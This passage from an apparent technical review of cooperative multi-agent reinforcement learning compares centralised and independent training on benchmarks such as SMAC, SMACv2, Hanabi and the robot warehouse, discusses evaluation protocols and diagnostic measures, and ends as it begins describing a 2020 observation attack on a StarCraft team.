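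*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Hu, Hady and colleagues, lists MPE, SMAC, Google Research Football and the Multi-Robot Warehouse first among the structured games. It also covers simulators of traffic, power and robotics, and newer environments in which language models act as the agents, though these environments still lack standard protocols. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still lists SMAC and SMACv2 among the main benchmarks, but cautions that simple coordination tasks are too small to support strong claims, that methods can overfit to SMAC's fixed maps, and that SMACv2 remains a game rather than a physical system.

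Using several maps from one environment only partly answers these concerns, since the maps share the same rules and scripted opponent. Yet Rutherford and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 papers, which found that half used a single environment and another 30% used two. They recommend testing cooperative methods with centralised training on at least SMAX, Hanabi and Overcooked. They also advise putting scores on a common scale and averaging within each environment before combining them, so that an environment with a dozen maps doesn't outweigh one with two.

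## Comparisons of algorithms: what centralised training gains

Researchers measure what centralised training gains by training the same team with and without team-wide information and comparing the returns. The cleanest comparisons use pairs such as IPPO and MAPPO, which differ only in what the critic receives. IA2C and MAA2C are another such pair, based on advantage actor-critic (A2C), a relative of PPO that has no clipping and uses each batch of experience only once. The independent counterpart of VDN and QMIX is independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns its own action values from the team reward. These comparisons include no attacker, but they provide the kind of undisturbed scores against which attack studies measure damage.

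### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

In 2020–21, Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, training each with five random seeds. They tuned every algorithm by grid search on one task per environment and kept those settings for the environment's other tasks. Q-learning methods and MADDPG can reuse stored experience, while the PPO and A2C methods discard it after each update, so the researchers gave the PPO and A2C methods ten times as many steps. These methods had 20 million steps instead of 2 million on the particle and foraging tasks, and 40 million instead of 4 million in SMAC and the warehouse. The table shows some of the mean returns over the five seeds, each taken at the best of 41 test points during training.

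| Task | IA2C | MAA2C | IPPO | MAPPO | IQL | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | −12.6 | −10.7 | −13.1 | −10.7 | −18.4 | −11.6 |
| Spread | −134.4 | −129.9 | −133.9 | −133.5 | −132.6 | −126.6 |
| SMAC, 3s5z | 18.6 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 16.4 | 19.7 |
| SMAC, corridor | 18.6 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| SMAC, MMM2 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 18.4 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
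| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 8.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 6.5 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 27.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the tiny warehouse, MAPPO delivers 55% more shelves than IPPO with four robots, but only 5% more with two, which is not a significant difference. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this contrast to the narrow passages, where four robots with a 3×3 view get stuck but two rarely do. Most of the foraging tasks are fully observable, so a centralised critic gets no extra information, and the centralised and independent versions of each algorithm score about the same.

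The SMAC results are less consistent. MAPPO scored 6 points more than IPPO on MMM2, but MAA2C scored only half as much as IA2C on corridor. The type of algorithm can also matter more than centralised training. In the warehouse, IPPO delivered 20 to 30 shelves without access to the state, while QMIX had that access and learned nothing. Two other centralised methods, MADDPG and COMA (an actor-critic method that estimates each agent's contribution), were the weakest on most tasks.

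The researchers attribute IQL's failures to outdated stored experience, a problem IA2C and IPPO avoid by learning only from their teammates' current behaviour. Independent learning works well enough when an agent can find a good policy from its own observations. In foraging, for example, an agent can earn a fair return by walking to the nearest food and trying to load it.

Centralised training did not solve the pallet robots' coordination problem. All nine algorithms played a repeated matrix game with a top payoff of 10, a safe payoff of 2 and a penalty for mismatched attempts at the 10. They all learned to get the 10 when the penalty was zero, but only the safe 2 when it was 25 or more.

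The independent learners in this table also shared one network among the agents, so the comparison isolates the benefit of a team-wide estimator. Sharing raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games, and raised them most where rewards were sparse. Agents that learned only from their own experience would therefore probably have done worse.

### Independent PPO on StarCraft

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps in 2020. After 10 million steps, its median win rate was 80% on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and it beat QMIX on all three. They quoted MAPPO figures of 0%, 9% and 80% from concurrent work. Performance on several hard maps fell when they gave their own critics the full state.

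They attribute IPPO's success partly to clipping, which they suspect reduces non-stationarity. Without clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tried, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. This is good evidence that clipping matters, but weaker evidence that it helps by reducing non-stationarity. PPO's clipping was designed to stabilise the learning of a single agent, and the experiment can't separate that general benefit from protection against changing teammates.

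Their other explanation is that the benchmark, SMAC, may let a team break a difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. In focus fire, for example, one Stalker can start shooting at a Zealot and the others can join in a moment later, whereas the pallet robots can't stagger their actions in this way.

### How much the implementation matters

In 2021, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* reported a 100% win rate for MAPPO on corridor, where the earlier figure was 0%. The researchers trained MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX on 23 SMAC maps, with six seeds and up to 10 million steps, and searched equally large grids of settings for each algorithm. On 22 of the maps, the median win rates of IPPO and the better version of MAPPO differed by less than 4 percentage points, or little more than one test battle in 32. The exception was 27m_vs_30m, the map with the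 largest team, where MAPPO won 94% of battles, IPPO 70% and QMIX 39%.

The paper traces MAPPO's performance to five choices:

- **What the critic receives.** SMAC's global state leaves out facts that an agent's own observation contains, such as its identity and legal actions. Joining all the observations together makes the input very large. The best critics received the global state plus the observation of the agent in question.
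- **How often each batch is reused.** Fifteen passes over the same data led to poor policies on MMM2 and corridor, while five or ten worked well.
- **Whether the batch is split.** With four mini-batches MAPPO solved none of the selected maps. A single undivided batch was best on 22 of 23.
- **How tightly updates are clipped.** A limit of 0.05 slowed learning but made the results more stable, and limits of 0.2 or more often gave worse policies.
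- **Batch size and scaling.** Small batches gave poor results. Rescaling the critic's targets never hurt and was essential on Spread, where returns range from below −200 to 0.

The first item gives a likely reason why a full-state critic did worse in the IPPO study. Splitting a batch into four hurt performance far more than removing the centralised critic did on almost any map.

Results for the same algorithm also differ between papers. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned IPPO on the 3s5z map itself and trained it for 40 million steps, but its return was 13.4, compared with about 20 for a winning team. In the MAPPO paper, IPPO won 97% of its battles on the same map with at most a quarter as much training.

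In the MAPPO paper's football scenarios, each agent's observation already describes the full state, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same algorithm. With three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%, but this difference is not evidence for centralised training.

### The 2025 benchmark

By 2025 those comparisons were out of date, and newer methods led on SMAC and Google Research Football. Several of them add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for trying unfamiliar or varied behaviour. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four of these (EOI, EMC, MASER and CDS) and seven other methods on tasks without an opponent. They used five seeds and gave every method the same number of steps on a given task, from 5 million on image-based games to 100 million on two Overcooked layouts. The table compares the four with two standard baselines.

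| Method | Foraging, 20×20 grid, 5 agents | Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots, hard | Overcooked, Cramped Room | Pressure Plate, 6 agents | Average training time in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.78 | 6.9 | 287 | −547 | 9 hours |
| MAPPO | 0.57 | 17.1 | 280 | −494 | 12 hours |
| CDS | 0.00 | 27.4 | 187 | −8,068 | 3 days |
| EOI | 0.03 | 12.1 | 280 | −9,221 | 2 days |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 | −5,257 | 3 days |
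| EMC | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0 | −12,348 | 19 days |

EMC took about 50 times as long as MAA2C in the warehouse and delivered nothing on this task. The researchers blame the way EMC and MASER derive their bonuses from estimated action values. When a team almost never earns a reward, those estimates contain little information, so the bonuses push the agents towards irrelevant goals.

The baselines did not perform best on every task. CDS was among the best methods in the warehouse, and MASER had the best return on Pressure Plate with four agents (−88, against −136 for MAPPO). In Cooperative Pong, where agents receive images, QMIX scored 200 and MAPPO 13. MAA2C also lost its speed advantage on the image-based games, where it took nearly four days on average, compared with 40 hours for QMIX.

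Papadopoulos and colleagues used default or previously published settings and did little tuning, because preliminary tests had shown no significant differences. Some results still look like a problem with settings. On Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages layout, MAA2C scored 488 and MAPPO 0.3, although the two algorithms are closely related and scored almost the same on the Cramped Room layout. The study makes a strong case that algorithms that lead on SMAC or football do not keep that lead in other kinds of teamwork. Because all eleven methods use centralised training, however, the study can't measure what centralised training gains.

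### Where independent learners fall behind

The best evidence for a centralised critic comes from Hanabi. In the MAPPO paper, MAPPO's critic received the player's own hidden cards during training, while IPPO's critic received only what the player could see. The average scores below are out of 25 and come from at least three seeds and up to 10 billion steps.

| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | Difference |
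|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 2.29 |

The gap grows with every added player, as it did with the number of robots in the warehouse. With five players, MAPPO's best run beat IPPO's best run by only 0.6, so much of the average gain came from having fewer poor runs, which matters to anyone who can train a team only once.

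*CoRe-MARL* (2026), which trains agents to redistribute resources across a network of service centres, also found an advantage for centralised training. Over the last 100 of 30,000 training episodes, MAPPO's average return was −5.68, a penalty 68% smaller than IPPO's −17.81. The difference looks more modest when measured in service. On a fixed set of 20 validation cases, MAPPO's final policy provided 11% more service overall than IPPO's and 31% more at the worst-served centre, and its service gap was 4.5% smaller.

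### Where the gain disappears

In Hanabi, Speaker-Listener and the crowded warehouse, the critic has information that an agent lacks and that strongly affects what the agent should do. Where local observations already contain most of what matters, the advantage of a centralised critic disappears or even reverses, as it did for MAA2C on corridor. Centralised and decentralised critics give the same policy gradient on average, as Amato notes, so a centralised critic can only help through more accurate or less noisy estimates, and its larger input can make those estimates harder to learn.

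*Coordination Matters* (2026) found that no training scheme was best on all its measures. In one setting, the returns were 1,573 for MAA2C, 912 for IPPO, 865 for MAPPO and 589 for QMIX. The apparent effect of centralised training therefore depends on which centralised method is compared with IPPO, since MAA2C's return was 72% higher and MAPPO's was 5% lower.

Centralised training also does not remove the loss in performance that comes from acting separately. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on a maintenance problem small enough to compute a nearly optimal central plan. Each agent inspects and repairs one of four components. If the system needs all four, an agent should keep its own component working whatever the others do, and the decentralised agents came within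 0.3% of the central plan on average. If any one component is enough, a repair is worthwhile only if the other agents are not already making one, and the average loss rose to 10.3%, with a loss of 6.3% for the best algorithm.

These agents still beat the best rules of thumb, so a study that didn't compare them with the central plan could have missed the loss. SMAC has no such reference, so a 95% win rate there isn't enough to tell how close a team is to the best that decentralised agents could do.

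### Few runs, unequal tuning and one benchmark

Most of these comparisons rest on five or six training runs per algorithm. With six runs each, a standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.8 times the standard deviation between runs. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the MAPPO paper reports standard deviations of 34 percentage points for MAPPO and 19 for IPPO, so the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 50 points or more. The observed gap of 1.6 points is therefore no evidence that the two are equally good.

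The choice of tasks can also change the ranking. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the original SMAC data in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. Across all 14 maps, QMIX outperformed VDN. On a subset of six, a typical number for a published paper, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so researchers who choose their maps after seeing the results have many chances to find a favourable set.

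The same study examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022, and a third of them gave no measure of uncertainty. Published scores for QMIX on MMM2 differed even between papers that matched on game version, training time and every other detail they reported. By 2021 the best win rates on most of the popular maps were at or near 100%, which makes it hard to tell good algorithms apart on those maps.

Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard protocol:

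1. Train each algorithm ten times, for 2 million steps if it reuses stored experience and 20 million if it does not.
2. Every 10,000 steps, test it on 32 episodes and report the mean return with a 95% confidence interval, together with the environment's own measure, such as the win rate.
3. Take the best joint policy found in training and test it again on 320 new episodes.
4. Rescale these returns to run from 0 to 1 on each task, and combine the tasks using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.
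5. Calculate a confidence interval for that mean by stratified bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the runs within each task, with replacement, and recomputes the result.
6. Report the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another on the same task.

The third step uses new episodes to remove much of a bias that affects the EPyMARL comparison. The best of 41 noisy test scores is partly luck, and luck tends to raise it more for algorithms whose scores vary more.

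The rescaling sets the worst algorithm in the study to 0 and the best to 1, so scores depend on which algorithms are included. MAPPO's return on Spread becomes 0.91 with all nine algorithms from the EPyMARL comparison, but 0.54 if COMA, by far the worst, is left out. Rescaled scores from studies with different sets of algorithms are therefore not comparable. These steps also cannot correct for unequal tuning, so the protocol separately calls for tuning every baseline with the same computing budget.

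The follow-up audit *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found little change. Scores for QMIX still varied widely on all but the easy SMAC maps, and the share of papers reporting the number of test runs had dropped from 75% in 2021 to 63%. Few papers still used independent learners as baselines. Without them, a paper can rank centralised methods but can't show that centralised training helped.

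The same trained policy can score quite differently from one evaluation to the next. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark in which learned agents defend a computer network. The benchmark's standard evaluation fixes the environment's randomness but not the agents', so the same command with the same seeds gives a different score each time. Six evaluations of one set of defenders averaged −883, and the researchers had been using the best of the six, 40 points above that average, as their reference. Another trained policy scored −187 when it sampled its actions and −552 when it always took the most likely one. If researchers let this policy sample its actions before an attack but had it take the most likely ones during the attack, its score would drop sharply even if the attack had no effect.

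## Diagnostic studies: what the benchmarks require of agents

A high benchmark score is evidence of teamwork under partial observability only if a team needs that skill to score well. Researchers test this by removing something the agents use, such as their observations or memory, and measuring how far the score falls. The result also affects how to interpret attack experiments. In the pallet task, for example, attacking the cameras cannot lower the score of two robots that ignore their cameras and always push to B.

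### StarCraft battles fought by the clock

If the starting state and transitions of a Dec-POMDP are deterministic, at least one optimal team policy is open-loop, meaning that each agent chooses its action from only the time step and its own identity. Ellis and colleagues used this to test how much randomness the original SMAC maps contain. They trained closed-loop and open-loop versions of MAPPO and QMIX, with three runs each. The closed-loop agents received their usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop agents received only the time step and their identity. Both versions could use the global state during training. Open-loop QMIX was trained only on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

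| Result of open-loop play | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO matched closed-loop play | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Well below closed-loop play, but still a high win rate | 27m_vs_30m, 8m_vs_9m (8 Marines against 9) |
| MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither algorithm found a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z, corridor |

A single open-loop team that wins on 2s3z proves that winning there doesn't require the usual observations. Failures are weaker evidence, because an algorithm can miss a winning script that exists. MAPPO failed to find one on 2c_vs_64zg, but QMIX then did. The four maps in the last row might also have winning scripts that neither algorithm found.

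The open-loop agents still got some information about the battle from the action mask, which changes as the battle unfolds. Suppose an agent at step 20 ranks attacking enemy 1 first, attacking enemy 2 second and moving right third. If enemy 1 is dead, the mask removes the first option and the agent attacks enemy 2, as if it had seen the death. The experiment therefore shows that agents can win without observing health, distances or teammates, but it does not show that a fixed list of actions would win.

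An open-loop team on 2s3z would keep its full score under any observation attack that did not change the mask. A normally trained team could still lose badly, because it may have learned to rely on observations it did not need. A drop in win rate under attack on this map therefore measures how much one trained policy depends on its inputs, and is only weak evidence of how much the task depends on them. The open-loop team's score would be a useful reference in such a study.

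### Predicting a team's values without its observations

Ellis and colleagues also tested how much QMIX's estimates of the team's value depend on the observations. For each map, they took three trained QMIX teams and recorded 8,192 episodes per team for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then masked chosen features of the observations and the state by setting them to zero, and trained a new network to reproduce the original team's joint values from the same episodes. With every feature masked, the new network had little information except how far the episode had advanced. The table gives the new network's root-mean-square error as a percentage of the average value.

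| Map | Everything masked | Nothing masked | Open-loop play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1% | 3.6% | high win rate |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1% | 3.6% | high win rate |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2% | 1.8% | good with QMIX |
| corridor | 7.8% | 3.7% | failed |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7% | 4.1% | failed |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12% | 5.2% | failed |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21% | 14% | failed |

The researchers conclude that the observations barely inform the values and that SMAC lacks randomness. The small errors do show that a trained team's battles follow much the same course every time. But an agent chooses between actions by comparing their values, and the differences can be much smaller than the values. If one action is worth 7.0 and another 6.8, a network that predicts 6.9 for both is wrong by less than 2% but can't help the agent choose. On corridor, the values could be predicted from the timestep to within 8%, yet open-loop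 agents could not learn the map. On 2c_vs_64zg, masking everything quadrupled the error, and masking enemy health alone caused most of the increase.

### SMACv2

SMACv2 keeps the StarCraft II engine and changes three things. First, it draws each team at random from three unit types of one StarCraft race (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), so an agent no longer knows in advance which unit it will control. Second, it randomises the starting positions. In "reflect" starts, the allied units appear anywhere on one side of the map and the enemies mirror them on the other. In "surround" starts, the allies begin in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. Third, it replaces the sight and attack ranges that all units shared in SMAC with each unit type's true ranges from StarCraft II, subject to a minimum attack range of 2.

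The enemy army has the same units as the learning team, plus some randomly chosen extra units on the unequal maps. Each race has five scenarios, with 5, 10 or 20 units a side, 10 against 11, or 20 against 23, for a total of 15. Training and test battles come from the same distribution, so a team has to handle new line-ups and positions but never a new type of unit.

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO, QPLEX and an open-loop version of MAPPO for 10 million steps with three seeds. The open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any map, even those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. They still had the action mask, so the mask alone was not enough once line-ups and positions varied. The value-prediction test supported this conclusion, since masking every feature raised the error by at least 12 percentage points on the five-unit maps, compared with at most 7 on the original maps.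 Enemy health was the most important single feature throughout the episode.

The paper describes win rates as roughly even on the equal maps but very low on the unequal ones, especially at 20 against 23. All the algorithms found the Zerg maps hardest, but larger teams alone did not make the task harder. QMIX clearly beat MAPPO on two Protoss maps. On the others, it learned faster but finished close to MAPPO. MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped, so it might have scored higher with more training. IPPO scored almost the same as MAPPO, which is consistent with the small gain from a centralised critic on the original maps. These baselines date from 2022, and three seeds are too few to rank algorithms that finish close together.

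### Hiding enemies from most of the team

Random battles make agents use their observations, but randomness alone doesn't make them need each other's information. In SMAC, units see further than they can shoot and the armies start close together, so a unit can approach and attack the nearest enemy without knowing what its teammates see. Ellis and colleagues therefore added the extended partial observability challenge (EPO), in which some agents can't see an enemy even when it is within their sight range.

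The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it normally. For every other agent, the environment makes one random draw with success probability $p$. If the draw fails, that enemy stays invisible to the agent for the rest of the episode. With the recommended setting of $p = 0$, only the agent that first spotted an enemy sees it. The others have to infer from that teammate's actions where the enemy is and whether it is worth attacking.

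EPO also removes the action mask, so agents can choose illegal actions, which do nothing. With the mask, the researchers had found little difference between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. They suspect that agents learned to strongly favour attack actions because the mask would block the impossible ones. This supports the suspicion that the mask also helped the open-loop teams on the original maps.

The challenge has one map per race, with six allies against five enemies. When every agent could see every enemy in range ($p = 1$), QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several maps. At $p = 0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and $p = 0.5$ was nearly as hard. These algorithms therefore depend heavily on the hidden information. The gap doesn't show how much better agents could do by reading each other's behaviour, because some of the loss may be unavoidable. An agent's movement can reveal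 roughly where an enemy is, but probably not how much health the enemy has left.

### Measuring memory and coordination

SMACv2 shows that removing the observations lowers performance, but not what agents use them for. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) develops measures of how agents use observations and applies them to trained IPPO and MAPPO teams in 37 scenarios.

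They begin with the memory–reactive gap, which compares recurrent agents, which have memory, with feed-forward agents, which react only to the current observation:

$$\Delta_{Mem} = J(\pi_{RNN}) - J(\pi_{FF})$$

Here $J$ is the average return. For deterministic robots in the pallet task, memory raises $J$ by about 0.7, the difference between following the majority of five readings and always pushing to B.

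The other measures use mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a robot pushes to A half the time and to B half the time, its action has one bit of uncertainty. If the robot always follows its latest camera reading, knowing the reading removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between reading and action is one bit. Conditional mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another when a third is already known.

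In the formulas below, $o_i$ is agent $i$'s current observation, $a_i$ its action and $h_i^-$ its record of earlier observations and actions. The full history $h_i$ combines $h_i^-$ with $o_i$.

| Measure | Formula | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Observation–action relevance | $I(o_i; a_i)$ | the current observation helps predict the action |
| History–action relevance | $I(h_i^-; a_i \mid o_i)$ | the past helps predict the action beyond the current observation |
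| Private information flow | $I(h_i; a_j \mid h_j)$ | agent $i$'s history helps predict $j$'s action beyond $j$'s own history |
| Action–action coupling | $I(a_i; a_j \mid o_i, o_j)$ | simultaneous actions are related beyond what current observations explain |
| Directed action information | average over time of $I(h_i^-; a_j \mid h_j^-)$ | agent $i$'s past helps predict $j$'s next action beyond $j$'s own past |

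Tessera and colleagues divide each value by the relevant uncertainty about the action, so that it falls between 0 and 1. In practice, they replace the full history with a recurrent network's internal state, or with a window of recent steps for agents without memory.

They trained each combination of algorithm and network type with ten seeds, tuned the settings for each scenario and gave every agent its own network. A scenario counts as benefiting from memory if the gap is statistically significant and history–action relevance exceeds a baseline, which they calculated by shuffling each agent's actions within an episode and recomputing the measure. For private information and the two kinds of coordination, the only test is whether the measure exceeds its shuffled average for at least one agent in at least one training set-up.

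### Results by suite

The 37 scenarios include nine SMAX versions of SMAC maps and three SMAX versions of SMACv2 maps. MaBrax is a fast version of Multi-Agent MuJoCo, and Overcooked V2 is a newer version of Overcooked that hides some information from each cook. The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion.

| Suite | Benefit from memory | Private information | Synchronous coordination | Coordination over time |
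|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
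| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Tessera and colleagues report that agents needed memory for high returns in only 43% of scenarios, although every scenario showed some statistical link between actions and history. The percentage depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Overcooked accounts for 16 of the 37 scenarios, and memory helped in none of those 16. In five of them, each cook sees the whole kitchen anyway. Memory helped in 16 of the other 21 scenarios (76%).

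The particle environments (MPE) were the only suite to meet all four criteria in every task, though there were just three tasks. The results also show how information flow affects behaviour. In Speaker-Listener, where one agent must guide another through a narrow message channel, memory raised the return by 14.8 and directed action information was the highest of the three tasks. In Spread, where agents have no messages and must work out which landmark each teammate is heading for, private information flow was highest. In Reference, where each agent sees the other's goal and can transmit it at every step through a wide channel, agents' actions depended least on history.

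Memory helped on every SMAX map, and most of all on 2s3z, which open-loop agents had mastered in the original SMAC. The two implementations differ, but both results could hold even if they didn't. A recurrent network can track time by counting steps, but a feed-forward network can't unless its observation includes the time. On a map where a timed script works well, memory may help simply because it lets agents track how far the battle has gone. Giving feed-forward agents the time step, as Ellis and colleagues did, would separate this benefit from the ability to infer hidden facts about the battle.

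Hanabi's failure is surprising because hints stay useful long after a teammate gives them. The recurrent agents scored only 0.28 points more than the feed-forward ones, a difference that was not significant. An earlier study, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), measured the mutual information in Hanabi between observations and actions at 69% of its maximum, and between histories and actions at 32%. It concluded that many common benchmarks require neither reasoning over time nor policies grounded in observations, and called for new benchmarks that require both.

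### What a trained policy can reveal about a task

Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures describe the behaviour of IPPO and MAPPO teams and that other algorithms could give different results for the same task. If recurrent robots in the pallet task never discovered the majority rule and settled for always pushing to B, the memory–reactive gap would be zero even though memory is worth 0.7. This could also have happened in Hanabi, where the researchers attribute the result to the algorithms' failure to exploit memory. A positive gap can also mislead if a good memoryless policy exists but the feed-forward network failed to learn it.

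If a policy succeeds without some ability, the task can be done without it. Showing that a task requires the ability is much harder, since it would mean ruling out every good policy that lacks it. A successful policy may also be far from the best one, so it only proves that the ability isn't needed to reach that policy's score. For example, feed-forward agents match recurrent agents on Overcooked V2, which shows that memory isn't needed to reach the recurrent agents' score, but that score may be low.

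Private information flow has a more basic problem. Under decentralised execution, agent $j$ draws its action from $\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$, so once $h_j$ is known, a teammate's history can't improve the prediction:

$$P(a_j \mid h_i, h_j) = \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j) \quad \Rightarrow \quad I(h_i; a_j \mid h_j) = 0$$

The true value is zero for every properly decentralised team, however much its members depend on each other. Positive estimates must come from the estimation method, which works with limited data and can account for $h_j$ only approximately. If two cameras point at the same door and the method captures robot 2's readings imperfectly, robot 1's readings will appear to help predict robot 2's push. Shuffling the actions does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between robot 2's push and its own readings.

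The researchers see support for the measure in Overcooked, where the share of layouts that passed rose from 20% in V1 to 82% in V2, which hides information by design. The estimate does seem to respond to that change, but the rise is weak evidence that agents use each other's private information. It could occur simply because V2 gives the cooks different observations, so that a teammate's record can fill gaps in an imperfect estimate.

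Directed action information can be positive for a decentralised team because it leaves out agent $j$'s current observation, through which $j$ may learn what $i$ just did. But a positive value doesn't prove influence. For example, robot 1's earlier readings help predict robot 2's next push because both robots are watching the same door, even if neither reacts to the other. Tessera and colleagues also caution that their measures capture statistical dependence, not causation.

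The pass rule is also lenient. With no real dependence, an estimate would have a roughly even chance of exceeding the shuffled average. With four independent training set-ups, the chance that at least one would pass is about 94%. A scenario that fails is therefore more informative than one that passes. The memory results are more reliable because they also require a significance test on returns. If memory never helped, 37 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false positives, far fewer than the 16 scenarios found.

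A small robustness test added random noise to the observations of feed-forward IPPO teams, with a standard deviation of up to half that of each feature. Returns fell more in Spread than in Reference, as expected from Spread's higher observation–action relevance. Two tasks are too few to establish a general relationship, and random noise is much milder than changes an attacker would choose to do the most damage. Agents that barely use their observations might withstand noise well and still fail when a teammate changes its behaviour.

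### Process-aware evaluation

Two teams can also earn the same return while working together differently. *Coordination Matters*, published in May 2026, proposes measuring the process as well as the result, along four dimensions: interference between agents, completion of joint tasks, division of labour, and wasted effort. Each environment needs its own measures for these dimensions.

The paper's main test environment is STAT, the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed, in which agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a time step. At each decision point, the researchers count:

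- **assignment conflicts**, the number of tasks chosen by more than one agent;
- **forced idling**, the number of agents that lose a conflict;
- **assignment diversity**, the number of different tasks that agents keep.

They also measure throughput, the number of tasks completed per time step. If five agents choose tasks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, there is one conflict, two agents are idle and three tasks have an agent. If they choose 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, there are two conflicts, but still two idle agents and three tasks with an agent.

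The researchers compared 276 pairs of algorithms across nine configurations. In 121 pairs, the average returns differed by at most 1%. Of these, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts and 38 in forced idling. Diversity and throughput varied less, partly because every deciding agent either keeps a task or idles. If two agents are deciding and average idling doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, diversity falls only from 1.9 to 1.8, so a twofold gap can be small in absolute terms.

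The reward function explains much of why conflicts barely affect the return. Before a deduction for elapsed time, the team earns about $30(1 + 0.1k)$ for its $k$-th completed task, or roughly 590 for 12 tasks, and each agent incurs a penalty of 1 per step. Losing a conflict wastes one agent's step and delays the finish by about one step at most, so with five agents it lowers the return by a few points out of several hundred. The effect on the return would be clear in a setting where a duplicated choice caused a collision.

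To test whether a penalty would make agents avoid conflicts, the researchers subtracted 1 from the training reward for every agent that lost a conflict. With five agents and 12 tasks, the conflict rate fell by 22.4% for FDQN (a factorised form of Q-learning), 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for IQL. The task return, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for all three. Because only the penalty changed, this is better evidence than the comparisons between algorithms, which differ in many ways.

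In Level-Based Foraging with two agents and full observability, MAPPO achieved a return of 0.984 and IQL 0.994, but IQL had 65% fewer failed attempts to load food and collected it 16% faster. The higher speed is a real advantage that the returns don't show. Failed loads are harder to interpret because they are not penalized. An agent that keeps trying to load until its partner arrives records a failure at every step, yet collects the food at the same time as one that stands still while it waits.

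Low interference can also mean that a team is doing very little. In the small warehouse with four robots, the environment cancelled 0.16% of MAPPO's movements because of obstruction and 2.3% of IPPO's, but MAPPO made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for IPPO. Both delivered far less than in the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, which used the same amount of training, so the difference between the algorithms may reflect failed training more than different styles of coordination. An attack that made robots stand still would also reduce obstruction, which is why *Coordination Matters* recommends reading its process measures together with task completion and return.

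## Experiments that alter what agents observe

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran what they believe was the first observation attack on a cooperative team. They trained five agents with QMIX on the 2s3z map and chose one of the two Stalkers as the victim. The attacker could change only this Stalker's input and aimed to minimize the team's total reward.

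### Choosing a harmful action

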